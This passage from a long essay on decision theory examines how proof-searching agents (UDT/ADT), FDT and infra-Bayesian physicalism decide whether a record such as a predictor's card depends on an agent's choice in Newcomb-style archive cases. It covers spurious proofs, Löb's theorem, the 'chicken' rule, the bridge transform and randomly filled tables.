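A deterministic program returns only one of the two numbers, so one of the two statements must have a false premise. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement with a false premise is true whatever comes after "then". So for an agent that takes one box, the statement "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 5,000,000" is also true. The agent doesn't act on this statement because it can't prove it.

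To see why, suppose the agent proved that two-boxing pays 1,000 and also that two-boxing pays 5,000,000. world() can't return both, so the agent could prove that it doesn't take both boxes. But 5,000,000 would be the largest payoff it had found, so it would take both boxes, and its axioms would have proved something false. If the axioms are sound, this can't happen. Slepnev points out that the agent therefore never notices that its other options are impossible, even with complete knowledge of itself and the world.

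A commenter on the essay gives an example of why the conditionals have to be provable and not merely true. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent's mathematical intuition assigns a high probability to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent then takes action 2, and both conditionals are true, the first only because the agent never takes action 1. An agent that accepted any true conditional about the card could make the same mistake.

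### Programs without parameters

Nesov noticed that world() has no inputs. Its code alone determines its output, so it is a constant program. A programmer could replace each call to agent() with the agent's full code, and no part of world() would then be labelled as the agent's choice. The calls therefore don't reliably show where the agent has control.

In Nesov's main example, the predictor uses a program called agent2(), which returns the same output as agent() but may have completely different code. An agent that looked only for its own code would think it controlled its action but not the prediction.

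Nesov also considers a version where world() receives the agent's action as a labelled input while agent2() still makes the prediction. The problem is the same, but the label makes it tempting for the agent to give its action more importance than the prediction. Nesov recommends putting the agent's program back into the world program, forgetting where it was inserted, and working out all the dependences from scratch.

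This leaves the question of how an agent can control a program whose output is already determined. Nesov answers that the agent usually can't infer that output in advance, but it can make statements about its own decision true by deciding. If it has proved that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, it can make it true that it one-boxes, and so get the $1,000,000. Nesov calls such a pair of proved statements a "moral argument" for one-boxing.

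Nesov calls this ambient control because the agent can control the world through any pattern that its decision implies something about, wherever the pattern is. The agent doesn't first have to identify its own instances. It can control a card that runs no computation if it can infer the card's contents from its decision.

### Three versions of the archive

Nesov doesn't discuss archives, but the method applies to them with a small change to the program. For simplicity, we assume that the clerks make no mistakes.

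```python
def world():
    clear = 1000
    entry = ...    # what the predictor reads
    opaque = 1000000 if entry == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 2:
        return opaque + clear
    return opaque
```

The three versions differ only in the line that sets the entry. The version with agent2() follows Nesov's example, and the other two extend it.

| How the program sets the entry | If agent() returns | Entry | Opaque box | world() returns |
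|---|---|---|---|---|
| entry = 1 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| entry = 1 | 2 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| entry = agent2() | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| entry = agent2() | 2 | 2 | $0 | $1,000 |
| entry = K, hidden but equal to agent() | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| entry = K, hidden but equal to agent() | 2 | 2 | $0 | $1,000 |

**A literal 1.** The entry line contains the number 1, and the agent knows of no connection between that number and itself. The next line therefore puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box whatever agent() returns. The payout lines add $1,000 if the agent takes both boxes, so it takes both. This is the same case as the founder's sign. The entry turns out to be a wrong prediction, but nothing the agent knew ruled that out.

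**A call to agent2().** The technicians fill in the entry by running agent2(), a program that the agent can prove equivalent to its own. If the agent assumes that its own program returns 1, it can infer that agent2() also returns 1, so the entry is 1 and the opaque box is full. If it assumes that its program returns 2, it can infer in the same way that the opaque box is empty and that it gets $1,000 from the clear one, so it takes one box.

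*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) explains what a CDT agent would do differently here. It divides an agent into a simulator, a correlator and an executive. The simulator tries to run pieces of code, and the correlator tries to prove that two pieces give the same result. The executive directs both and picks the best action. A CDT agent has no correlator. It can't finish simulating agent2(), so it treats the result as an unknown number. It then takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the number is.

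**A hidden constant.** This time the entry is a fixed number, K. The agent can't see K's value but knows that it equals the agent's own output. The agent can't learn this from the code of world(), which shows only the name K, so it has to learn it some other way, perhaps from the technicians, and add "K = agent()" to its premises. The deduction then proceeds as it did for agent2(), and the agent takes one box. The deduction doesn't depend on how K came to match, so it would work just as well for a known match with no mechanism behind it.

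If K were 2, the agent would still take one box, and its premise would be false. So the agent can *know* that K matches only if K is 1. An outsider who trusted the technicians and understood the agent's method could work this out without opening the drawer. The agent can't do so before it chooses, because it would first have to prove that its search would find no other payoffs. That requires proving that its own axioms are consistent, which a consistent system of this strength can't do.

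Clerical slips would make the conditionals uncertain, so an agent that needs proofs couldn't use them in this form. Dai's original version can handle slips because it uses probabilities. If the mathematical intuition assigns a 99% probability to the card matching the output, the agent takes one box, as it would under FDT.

### When the hidden entry becomes visible

The agent in the first program sees the entry but knows of no link between it and its own output, while the agent in the third knows of the link but can't see the entry. Either piece of knowledge is harmless by itself. If someone shows the third agent that K is 1, it can reason as follows.

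1. K is 1.
2. K equals agent().
3. So agent() returns 1.
4. So agent() doesn't return 2.
5. So if agent() returns 2, world() returns any amount at all.

The last step is valid because the premise "agent() returns 2" is now provably false. The agent can prove both that two-boxing pays nothing and that it pays $5,000,000, so its decision depends on how it uses the proofs rather than on the money in the boxes. If it stops at the first proof it finds for each action, and the first one for two-boxing gives a payoff of zero, it takes one box. If it looks for the largest payoff, as Slepnev's agent does, it takes both.

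*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes the general problem. The method depends on working out what would follow from each action, and it fails once the agent can infer which action it will take.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent can run into this problem without a card, by knowing too much about itself. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives an example in which an agent can take $5 or $10 and receives whichever it takes. The agent looks for a proof of what each action pays, keeps the first payoff it finds for each, and chooses the action with the larger one. It also knows the order in which it searches.

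The example explains the agent's mistake using Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S.

- Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the $5.
- Then there is a proof that it doesn't take the $10, and so a proof that taking the $10 would pay nothing.
- The agent finds that proof before the ordinary one, compares $5 with nothing, and takes the $5.
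- So if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5.
- By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, and it does.

Proofs of this kind are called spurious. They are valid but irrelevant to what the action would really bring about. The agent makes no invalid inference, but it takes the $5 because of a statement about the $10 that is true only because the agent takes the $5.

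In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first raising the problem and shows how it could arise by accident. Suppose verifying the better action's utility takes a long calculation. The ordinary proof must include that calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it. An agent that begins with the actions whose proofs are likely to be short might find the spurious proof first.

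### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a rule to block spurious proofs. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. People call this "playing chicken with the universe".

The rule is less reckless than it sounds, because the agent should never have to carry it out. If the agent proved that it wouldn't take both boxes, it would take both, making the conclusion of the proof false, and a sound system can't prove anything false. The rule therefore keeps the agent from proving that it won't take a particular action, which stops the conditionals about its other options from becoming trivially true.

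*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) uses the rule to prove that an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device it can use to check whether any given statement has a proof. The code of world() is enough to prove that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,000. If there were also a proof that one-boxing pays 42, the two proofs would together show that the agent doesn't take one box. By the rule, it would then take one box, so a sound system would have proved something false. There is therefore no proof that one-boxing pays any amount other than 1,000,000, and the agent correctly compares 1,000,000 with 1,000.

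No real agent has an oracle, so Nesov also gives a finite version. Suppose the ordinary proofs are at most L long. If there were also a spurious proof no longer than L, the agent could combine it with an ordinary one to prove, in only slightly more than 2L, that it won't take the action. So the agent can protect itself by checking proofs up to about that length, as long as it knows L. A commenter objected that changing this limit changes the agent's program and might change L too, and Nesov accepted that it might.

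The rule gives a strange result when the card is visible. If the card shows 1, the agent can prove that it won't take both boxes, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000. If the card shows 2, the agent can prove that it won't take one box, so it takes only the opaque box, which is empty. In both cases the premise that the card matches the agent's output is false. So no visible card can be sure to match this agent's output, and the rule doesn't specify how to respond to one that is.

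Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and that it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. But for the simple agents in the paper, Benson-Tilsen proves that the only search order guaranteed to lead to the best action has the same effect as the rule. For each action, the agent has to start its search with the highest payoff that any action could have. If an action is provably ruled out, the agent will then assign it that payoff, which favors taking it.

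The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. The nearest equivalent is to have the agent try every action at random with some small probability, so that it has experience of each. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* notes that even a small chance of a terrible action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. Random actions could also mislead an agent in the archive, because their results can differ from those of the same actions taken by choice. If a fresh random draw made the agent take both boxes on a day when the card read "one box", it would get $1,001,000. It might conclude that two-boxing pays well, although deliberate two-boxing would have led to a different card.

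*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that contradictions can return through things that correlate with the agent's choice. Suppose the agent can prove from brain scans that a perfect predictor will predict it takes $5, without first proving anything about its own choice. But if the agent takes $10, the predictor must predict $10. Taking $10 then implies a contradiction, from which any payoff follows.

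This objection doesn't seem to work against Slepnev's agent with an oracle. A proof that taking $10 leads to a contradiction is already a proof that the agent won't take $10, even though it goes through the predictor, so the rule would apply. The objection could work against a limited agent that stops searching just before it draws this conclusion. It is harder to answer the essay's other complaint, that the rule is a "hack" that avoids one contradiction without saying how to construct counterfactuals in general. Slepnev concedes something similar about earlier versions of the theory, for which nobody could say exactly how a "silly" counterfactual differed from a serious one.

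### Dependence on what the agent knows

If dependence is what the agent can infer, then whether a card depends on an agent's choice seems to vary with what the agent knows. Suppose two agents have cards that came from accurate runs of their own procedures. The first knows where its card came from, while the second knows only that there is a card with a number on it. The first infers that the card will match its choice, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The second can't infer anything about the card from its choice, so it takes both boxes. Last month's run was given the same information and returned the same answer, so the second agent's opaque box is empty and it gets $1,000.

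On the view that origin decides, the second agent's card depended on the agent's procedure all along, but the agent didn't know it. This is the more natural description, because it would be odd to say that the technicians could create the dependence by telling the agent how they filled in the card.

Knowing more can also leave an agent worse off. In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program and learn the prediction before it chooses. The prediction then looks like the literal 1 in the first program, something fixed that the choice can't affect, so the agent takes both boxes. If the predictor foresees this, it leaves the opaque box empty. A less powerful agent that couldn't finish the simulation might have proved that the two programs would agree, and taken one box.

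Nesov suggests that the agent should avoid learning the prediction too early. The predictor predicts one-boxing only if it can prove that the agent takes one box. The agent takes both boxes if it proves, within a small number of steps, that the predictor predicted one-boxing. This design is meant to keep the agent from proving what the prediction is, while still letting it prove what the prediction would be *if* it took one box. Nesov thinks this combination may be what it means to control an event, but leaves open the problem of showing that the agent and the predictor would both arrive at one-boxing.

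A defender of the view can reply that an agent has to choose based on what it can infer, so a link it doesn't know about can't give it a reason to take one box. The second agent made the best choice it could with its information, even if it would have done better to ask the technicians a question first. Armstrong accepts a similar consequence for pragmatic FDT.

This is a good reply about what the agent should do, but a less convincing account of what the card depends on, because people can often be wrong or ignorant about what depends on their choices. Someone who doesn't know that a switch controls the heating has no reason to touch it to get warm, but it controls the heating anyway.

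Choosing also may not require ignorance of what one will choose. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) discusses "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Someone can be almost certain that they will accept a good job and still compare it with the alternative. This is less of a problem for the proof-searching agent than it may seem, because a confident prediction isn't a proof. An agent that is 99% sure it will take one box can still ask what would follow from taking two without being able to deduce every possible answer.

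Defining dependence by what follows from a complete description of the world would make it less subjective, but too much would follow. The description would include the contents of the card and the agent's whole program, so it would imply the agent's action. It would then also imply every conditional about the action the agent doesn't take, because their antecedents would be false. Slepnev's model with the oracle avoids this by defining dependence relative to a particular formal system, which has the complete code but can't prove what the agent will do. A stronger system could prove it, so somebody still has to choose what the agent may reason from, much as the FDT agent facing Death has to hold Death's observations fixed while letting the entry in the appointment book vary.

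## Physical manifestation decides

In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that identifies computations by the state of the physical world rather than by what an agent can prove. A universe *realizes* a computation if its physical state determines the computation's output, whether or not anything carried out the steps. A card with a procedure's output written on it realizes that output, even in a closed drawer, if it would have shown something else had the procedure returned something else.

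Kosoy and Appel were addressing a different problem. Many formal models of an agent describe the world only through the agent's own observations, which gives the agent strange beliefs. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives the example of a towel that lands on a machine's camera and turns every pixel black. This event is very simple to describe in terms of the machine's data, so the machine gives serious weight to the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever it happens. A physicist would dismiss this, because nothing in physics singles out that camera. Kosoy and Appel's agent instead starts with a description of the whole universe and looks for places where its own program is running, so it needs a definition of when a universe runs a program.

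Kosoy's informal definition compares how the physical world would look if the program returned one output with how it would look if the program returned another. If it would look the same, the agent can't be sure that the universe is running the program. If the two descriptions have no possible state in common, the universe is running it. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe is running the program.

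### Results, states and sets of distributions

The theory begins with a set of possible computational results, which Kosoy and Appel call Γ. Each member of Γ assigns an output to every program under consideration. Only one of these assignments is correct, but the agent doesn't know which. In the archive case there is one program, the agent's procedure applied to today's situation, so Γ = {1, 2}, where 1 stands for taking one box and 2 for taking two.

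Φ is the set of physical states. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, with states described in terms of drawers and cards, or of atoms. A state can also be an entire history of the universe. We start with a Φ that contains only the two numbers the card might show, 1 and 2.

A hypothesis, Θ, is a set of joint probability distributions over Γ and Φ. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about them, meaning that it doesn't consider any one more likely than another, and it judges each option by the worst distribution in the set. The theory needs Knightian uncertainty because an agent already certain that 2 + 2 = 4 has no other possibility to compare, so the universe would always count as running 2 + 2. According to Kosoy, if the agent used a single distribution, more or less every program would count as running all the time.

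Knightian uncertainty also lets the agent handle output counterfactuals. To suppose that its procedure returns 2, the agent keeps only the distributions in its set that assign probability zero to output 1. The agent hasn't ruled out either output, so neither supposition contradicts its beliefs, even though one of the outputs is still impossible, as Topper would point out.

### The bridge transform

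The *bridge transform* finds the realized computations. To each pair of a computational result and a physical state, it adds the set of results that the physical facts leave open. If this set is {1}, the physical facts determine that the procedure returns 1, while {1, 2} means that both results remain open.

Marcus Ogren, who restated the theory in 2025, illustrates this with 7 × 9. The product would remain open only if nothing in the physical world depended on it. That would require that nobody had ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, done it in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. A gardener who plants 63 tulips in seven rows of nine realizes the product without multiplying.

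Let y be a computational result, α the set of results left open, and x a physical state. The bridge transform of Θ contains a distribution θ over triples (y, α, x) if and only if θ meets two conditions.

1. Wherever θ(y, α, x) is above zero, y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace each y with s(y), discard the triples in which s(y) is not a member of α, and then ignore α. The resulting distribution over pairs of results and states must belong to Θ.

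Kosoy and Appel write the second condition as

pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ

Here (s × id)∗ makes the replacement, χ discards the triples that no longer fit, and pr removes α. Discarding triples lowers the total probability, so the theory allows probabilities that add up to less than 1.

The second condition means that replacing the true output with any other that α leaves open must give a world that the hypothesis allows. Suppose the card is a perfect record, so Θ allows only two pairs: output 1 with a card showing 1, and output 2 with a card showing 2. If α were {1, 2} when the card shows 1, we could replace output 1 with output 2, but Θ excludes output 2 with a card showing 1. So α must be {1}, and the card realizes the output.

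The founder's sign shows 1 whatever the procedure returns, so Θ allows either output with a sign showing 1. The same replacement therefore does no harm, and α can be {1, 2}.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later paper that builds on the theory, notes that using every possible function s "doesn't feel fully principled". A function can, for instance, change the outputs of many unrelated programs at once. Here there is only one program with two possible outputs, and so only four functions, so using them all seems harmless.

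The transform determines which computations are realized under a given hypothesis, but the agent still has to find the right hypothesis. Kosoy's agent starts with a wide range of hypotheses, favors the simpler ones, and narrows them down using evidence. A card showing 1 could be a faithful record or a painted sign, so the agent needs the archive's track record or paperwork to tell which it is.

### A recorder that makes mistakes

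Kosoy and Appel prove a simple result for a program with two possible outputs. Let φ₁ be the distribution over physical states if the program returns 1, and φ₂ the distribution if it returns 2. The *total variation distance* between them is half the sum of their differences over all states:

d = ½ Σ |φ₁(x) − φ₂(x)|

The distance d is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. The highest probability that the program is *not* realized is 1 − d.

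Suppose a machine in the archive records the procedure's output on the card and gets it wrong 10% of the time.

| | Card shows 1 | Card shows 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure returns 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Procedure returns 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The distributions differ by 0.8 in each column, so d = ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, and the bound on "not realized" is 0.2. This is twice the error rate because the machine is equivalent to one that copies the output 80% of the time and tosses a coin the other 20%. The coin is right half the time, so the machine is right 90% of the time, but the full 20% counts toward the bound because a card that came from a coin toss doesn't depend on the output, even when it matches.

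The founder's sign has the same distribution in both rows, so d is 0 and the bound is 1. The sign might not realize the output.

Kosoy and Appel don't apply this result to Newcomb's problem, but the distance turns out to be closely related to the money. If the card is right with probability R, and R is above one half, then d = 2R − 1. One-boxing is better than two-boxing by

d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

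With the 10% error rate this comes to $799,000. In the earlier case, where clerks kept recopying the card with a 1% chance of error each time, d is 0.98 raised to the number of copyings. After 341 copyings, d is about 0.00102, so the bound on "not realized" is roughly 0.999. An FDT agent should still take one box, though it gains only about $19. If the stakes are high enough, the agent can have a reason to act as if a record might settle something, even when it is nearly certain that the record settles nothing.

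### Outputs without steps

Kosoy and Appel don't discuss logs, replays or lookup tables either, so what follows is an inference from their definition. It also requires considering each object by itself, because the theory is about what the whole *universe* realizes. The universe includes last month's run and today's choice, which both realize the output without the card, so we have to restrict Φ to the card to find out what it contributes.

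Suppose the procedure that compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing gets each sum from a smaller program, and the agent is uncertain about both sums. The card then determines the result of the comparison but not the sums, because it would look the same if one-boxing had been worth $985,000. It narrows the possible pairs of values to those in which one-boxing is worth more. Kosoy and Appel call something like this partial realization.

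| Object considered alone | Today's output | The two sums | Outputs on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Settled | Narrowed down | Open |
| Replay | Settled | Settled | Open |
| Full compiled table | Settled | Narrowed down | Settled |
| Copy of the program that nobody runs | Open | Open | Open |

The replay settles what the sums are because it passes through the states in which they appear, and those states would have been different if the original run had produced different sums. The replay realizes as much as a re-run on the same input, even though the record fixes each state. A full compiled table realizes over a million outputs but does not settle what the sums are, because a procedure that added $7 to both sums before comparing them would fill in the same table.

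The last row shows how much this theory differs from Chalmers's account. A working machine that nobody has switched on has the dispositions Chalmers requires, but nothing about it yet shows what its program returns. The copies of Klara attached to Olympia are idle in the same way on the original input. They leave the same results open whether they work or jam, so jamming them with a piece of metal wouldn't change what Olympia realizes, and the theory avoids Maudlin's puzzle about idle machinery.

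The drawback is that "running a program" no longer means what most people mean by it. Kosoy explains to Filan how an agent would work out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own program with a red room as input, and asks whether the universe would look different depending on which hand that program raised. If so, the universe is running the program on that input, and the agent should expect to see the room. By the same test, a card recording which hand the agent would raise seems to be enough for the universe to count as running the program.

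This depends partly on what counts as the program's output. Ogren describes a computation whose output is the precise response of every neuron in someone's brain to a kiss in a thunderstorm. A card that says "pleasant" would narrow down that output but not fully specify it. But if the output is a choice between one box and two, one word is enough to specify it. The theory therefore explains well what it means for a card to depend on a procedure, but its account of what it means to be an instance of one is doubtful.

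### Inverted records

A machine that always gets the output wrong is as informative as one that always gets it right. If the card shows 2 when the procedure returns 1, and 1 when it returns 2, then d is 1 and the card certainly realizes the output. MacAskill's calculator with reversed signs is therefore no problem here, since both calculators give the answer to the same sum. To choose well, the agent still has to know how the predictor reads the card, as it did with the coded table.

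Kosoy and Appel use faithful and inverted records to show that an output realized under each of two hypotheses need not be realized under their average. The record always matches the output under the first hypothesis and is always the opposite under the second, so it realizes the output under either one. But in an even mixture of the two, the card is equally likely to show 1 or 2 whichever value the procedure returns, so the distance falls to 0.

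A card can realize its output even if the agent is unsure which code the technicians used, because the theory applies the bridge transform to each of the agent's hypotheses separately and averages afterwards. If the agent gives each of two codes a 50% chance, the card realizes the output under both hypotheses, although the agent couldn't decipher the card.

The loss occurs only when the chance is part of a single hypothesis. Suppose a technician tossed a coin to choose the code. If the hypothesis describes only the card, it doesn't determine the output. If it also describes the codebook that the technician left in the drawer, it does, although the codebook alone wouldn't be enough either.

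### Fake memories

A policy assigns an action to every possible history of observations and actions. The agent works out the worst expected loss for each policy and picks the policy with the smallest. Let G be the agent's program. The simplest way to suppose that the agent follows a policy π is to require G(h) = π(h) for every history h. Kosoy and Appel call this counterfactual "naive" and think it requires too much of the agent.

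Their objection is that someone could run the agent's program with false memories. An agent that has to answer for what it does in that condition can't trust its own memories, and so can't learn anything from experience. Under their "fair" counterfactuals, the agent answers for its action after a history only if the history is real. A history is real if the universe also realizes the agent's program at every earlier point in it, with the actions the agent remembers taking. (A further condition excludes histories in which the agent's computer has given it false results.)

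Filan asks whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the chain. Kosoy answers that neither would, as long as the agent's observations and actions continue from where they stopped, so the continuity is logical rather than physical.

In the archive case, the history contains only one observation, the description of the boxes. It contains no earlier actions to fake, so the agent answers for last month's run under either kind of counterfactual. To see how the two kinds differ, suppose a technician first asks the agent whether it is ready. The agent's procedure always returns "yes", and then the agent sees the boxes.

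Suppose that last month the technicians saved time by skipping the question and loading a memory of having said "yes". Today the technician does ask the question, and the agent says "yes". Under the definition, a history is real if the universe realizes the earlier step anywhere, so the remembered history is real even though the technicians skipped the question last month. The agent is therefore responsible for last month's output as well as today's.

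Now suppose the technicians loaded a memory of having said "no". The agent never says "no", so this history can't have happened anywhere in the universe. The agent treats whatever the procedure returned in that condition as a fact about its surroundings that it can't control.

The same reasoning applies to a staged replay. If the playback starts with the question and goes through every recorded state, it realizes the whole history. If it starts with the boxes, the original run has already realized the missing part. But if somebody splices in a picture of the agent saying "no", the picture doesn't depend on what the procedure returns for that question, so the agent isn't responsible for anything that follows.

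This rule can cost an agent $1,000,000. Suppose the predictor fills today's box according to what the procedure returned after the false memory of saying "no". An agent using naive counterfactuals would choose a policy of taking one box after "no" and both boxes after "yes". Its procedure would then have returned "one box" last month, and it would leave today with $1,001,000. An agent using fair counterfactuals sees no benefit in planning for a history that can't be real, so it takes both boxes today and in the worst case gets only $1,000.

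Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative. They have proved that it depends only on what a policy does after histories the policy itself could lead to, but they haven't yet proved that agents using it will learn well. The paper on quantum mechanics uses naive counterfactuals because they are simpler, and notes that its theorems hold for both kinds of counterfactual.

### What the agent can't rule out

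The bridge transform can establish that physics determines an output, but not that physics leaves it undetermined, because a finer description of the world might always include a dependence that a coarser one missed. As far as anyone can see, the founder's sign doesn't depend on the procedure, but there could be a pattern in the atoms of the paint that does. The highest probability that a computation is realized is therefore always 1, as *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out, and only the bound on the probability that it is not realized is informative.

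In the theory, an agent's losses depend on which computations are realized and what they output. The agent judges everything by the worst case. If it would prefer that some program not run, the worst case is always one in which the program runs, so this preference can never affect what the agent does. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that realizing more computations never increases the agent's loss, which they call the monotonicity principle.

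Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Under the principle, having neither experience is at least as bad as having either one alone, and having both is at least as good as having either one alone. So nothing is worse than death for a selfish agent, and nothing is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about for an agent with wider concerns. An agent in the archive could therefore never prefer that the technicians not run its procedure on a terrifying description.

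Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest several explanations. They find it most plausible that a perfect physicalist would obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. They also consider that something may be wrong with the theory, or that people should accept the consequences.

A separate worry is whether what physics settles is objective. The last section described two agents with accurate cards, only one of which knows where its card came from. The informed agent's hypothesis links the card to its output, so for this agent the bound on "not realized" is 0. The other agent's hypothesis may contain no such link, in which case the bound is 1. Kosoy and Appel raise a more general version of this problem, which is that any computational fact a hypothesis asserts automatically counts as realized under it.

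Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent is itself a physical thing. Once it has learned a hypothesis, its knowledge is part of the state of the universe, and anyone who knows that the agent is rational should agree that the fact is realized. This may lead the two agents to agree after they exchange information, but it doesn't show which of them was right beforehand. Kosoy and Appel would like a theorem showing when physicalist agents must agree, but they haven't proved one.

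One critic told Kosoy that the theory gives consistent answers but no reason to accept its starting point, which is that a universe has an assignment of outputs to programs as well as a physical state. Kosoy replied that a philosophical claim is supported if people can build on it an elegant mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements. That is a fair standard for a research programme, but it gives an agent facing Newcomb's problem little reason to prefer this theory's answer to another's.

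### Ogren's revision

Ogren's 2025 restatement, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the monotonicity principle by changing the bridge transform. The new *conservative* bridge transform has two main steps.

First, it takes the distributions that the original transform allows and ranks them by how much they leave open. It keeps only those that leave the most open, in which physics settles no more than the hypothesis requires. Then it adds the distributions that result from swapping in other computational results that physics leaves open, so that the agent remains uncertain about those results.

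The conservative transform changes nothing important for a perfect record, because the hypothesis already requires the card to settle the output. For the founder's sign, the original transform allows both {1} and {1, 2} as the set of results left open, while the conservative transform allows only {1, 2}, so the agent can conclude that the sign does not realize its output. The agent can also prefer that a program not run, since it can sometimes be sure that the program isn't running.

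The revised, conservative transform lacks a useful property of the original, under which a more specific hypothesis never introduces a possibility that a vaguer one excluded. Ogren shows this using a universe with only one physical state. If the agent is completely uncertain whether a program returns 1 or 2, the conservative transform implies that physics has no connection with the program. If the agent then adopts the more specific hypothesis that the program returns 1, the transform implies that physics settles the output, which the vaguer hypothesis had ruled out.

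Kosoy and Appel considered this kind of change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Ogren thinks the largest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning for physicalist agents, so it is still unclear how much the revision would interfere.

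## A table that matches by chance

Most of the records so far that matched the agent's choice came from a run of its procedure, so it was hard to tell whether the match or the record's origin mattered. A table filled in at random can match the agent's choices without coming from its procedure. Suppose a clerk who has never heard of the agent tosses a coin for each of the 1,048,576 rows of a full table, writing "one box" for heads and "two boxes" for tails. By luck, every row contains what the agent's procedure would return. The predictor reads today's row, which the agent can't see, and fills the opaque box accordingly.

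| Position | Is the entry linked to the agent's choice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs suffice | Yes | The table pairs the same inputs with the same outputs |
| Counterfactual structure is required | Only if the procedure has no inner states | The table responds correctly to every input, but has no intermediate steps |
| Origin decides | No | Nobody ran the procedure to produce the table |
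| Inference decides | Only if the agent knows about the match | The agent can then use the match as a premise |
| Physical manifestation decides | Not as far as anyone can show | The coin gives the same chances whatever the procedure returns, so the distance is zero |
| Evidential decision theory | The question doesn't arise | The agent takes one box if it thinks a match is more than 50.05% likely, for whatever reason |

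CDT takes both boxes, as it does with every record.

### Lesions and pink calculators

FDT's defenders already have a case in which a strong correlation gives the agent no reason to act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it get a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The stakes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the FDT agent smokes because no predictor has reasoned about what its procedure will return.

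They support this contrast with a test from an earlier essay by Yudkowsky. A CDT agent that would commit itself to one-boxing before the prediction would turn down a commitment not to smoke, even before the cancer spreads, because that commitment would do nothing to prevent cancer. So even a CDT agent treats the two cases differently.

By this test, the chance table is in the same category as the lesion. Even if the agent committed to one-boxing before the clerk tossed the coins, the opaque box would still have a 50% chance of being full, so the agent would give up $1,000 for nothing.

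The case for the table is even weaker than the case for the lesion, which at least makes smoking and cancer correlate across a population. If the clerk filled in tables for a thousand agents, about half of the entries for today would be wrong. A lucky match is more like the pink calculators in Paris and Tokyo. If they also happened to have the same serial number and the same scratch on the lid, the coincidence would be more remarkable, but buying a green calculator in Paris still wouldn't change the one in Tokyo. Similarly, a table that matches the agent by luck in a million rows is more remarkable than a card that matches in one, but it doesn't depend on the agent any more than the card does.

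FDT should therefore deny dependence here and recommend taking both boxes.

### What "the same function" allows

But FDT's definition seems to imply the dependence. It applies whenever two systems compute the same function, and the chance table gives the same output as the agent's procedure for every input. As Soares and Levinstein put it, all instantiations of a function "will counterfactually co-vary" in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines. Neither statement includes a condition on how the instantiations came to agree.

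A defender could exclude the chance table by saying that a table only stores answers and so computes nothing, but that would exclude the compiled table too. Requiring a shared history would also exclude the chance table, but it would rule out calculators that humans and aliens built separately, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to include. They suggest that logical or mathematical structures "underlie or explain the convergence" in such cases.

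A better repair, suggested by the word "explain", is for FDT to require that the procedure's output help explain what the record contains. An alien calculator, for example, displays 7336 because its circuits add and 7336 is the sum of the two numbers. The clerk's entry would fail the requirement, since it reads "one box" because a coin landed heads, regardless of what the agent's procedure returns. The card would pass because of last month's run.

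This repair fits all of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, although "explain" needs an account as much as "depend" did. It would also help with the worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* about a part of the US economy that "just happened to be isomorphic" to the agent's algorithm, because a coincidental match wouldn't count, whether or not anyone could find it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a related approach, in which an agent's beliefs about its own policy and about its surroundings can be coupled because the same causes may have shaped both and the agent is uncertain what those causes were. The clerk's coin shares no such cause with the agent, so the agent learns nothing about the entry from its own policy. But the lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer, so requiring a common cause separates the chance table from a predictor without separating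 the lesion from one.

A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* proposes much the same test as the view that inference decides what counts as an instance. If a table matches only by chance, an agent can't infer the table's entry by assuming an output unless somebody has already told the agent that the entry matches.

### When the entry might be genuine

An agent would rarely know for sure that a coin produced the entry. Let p be the probability that the entry came from the agent's procedure, and let r be the chance that an unrelated entry says "one box". If entries from the procedure are always right, FDT's expected values are

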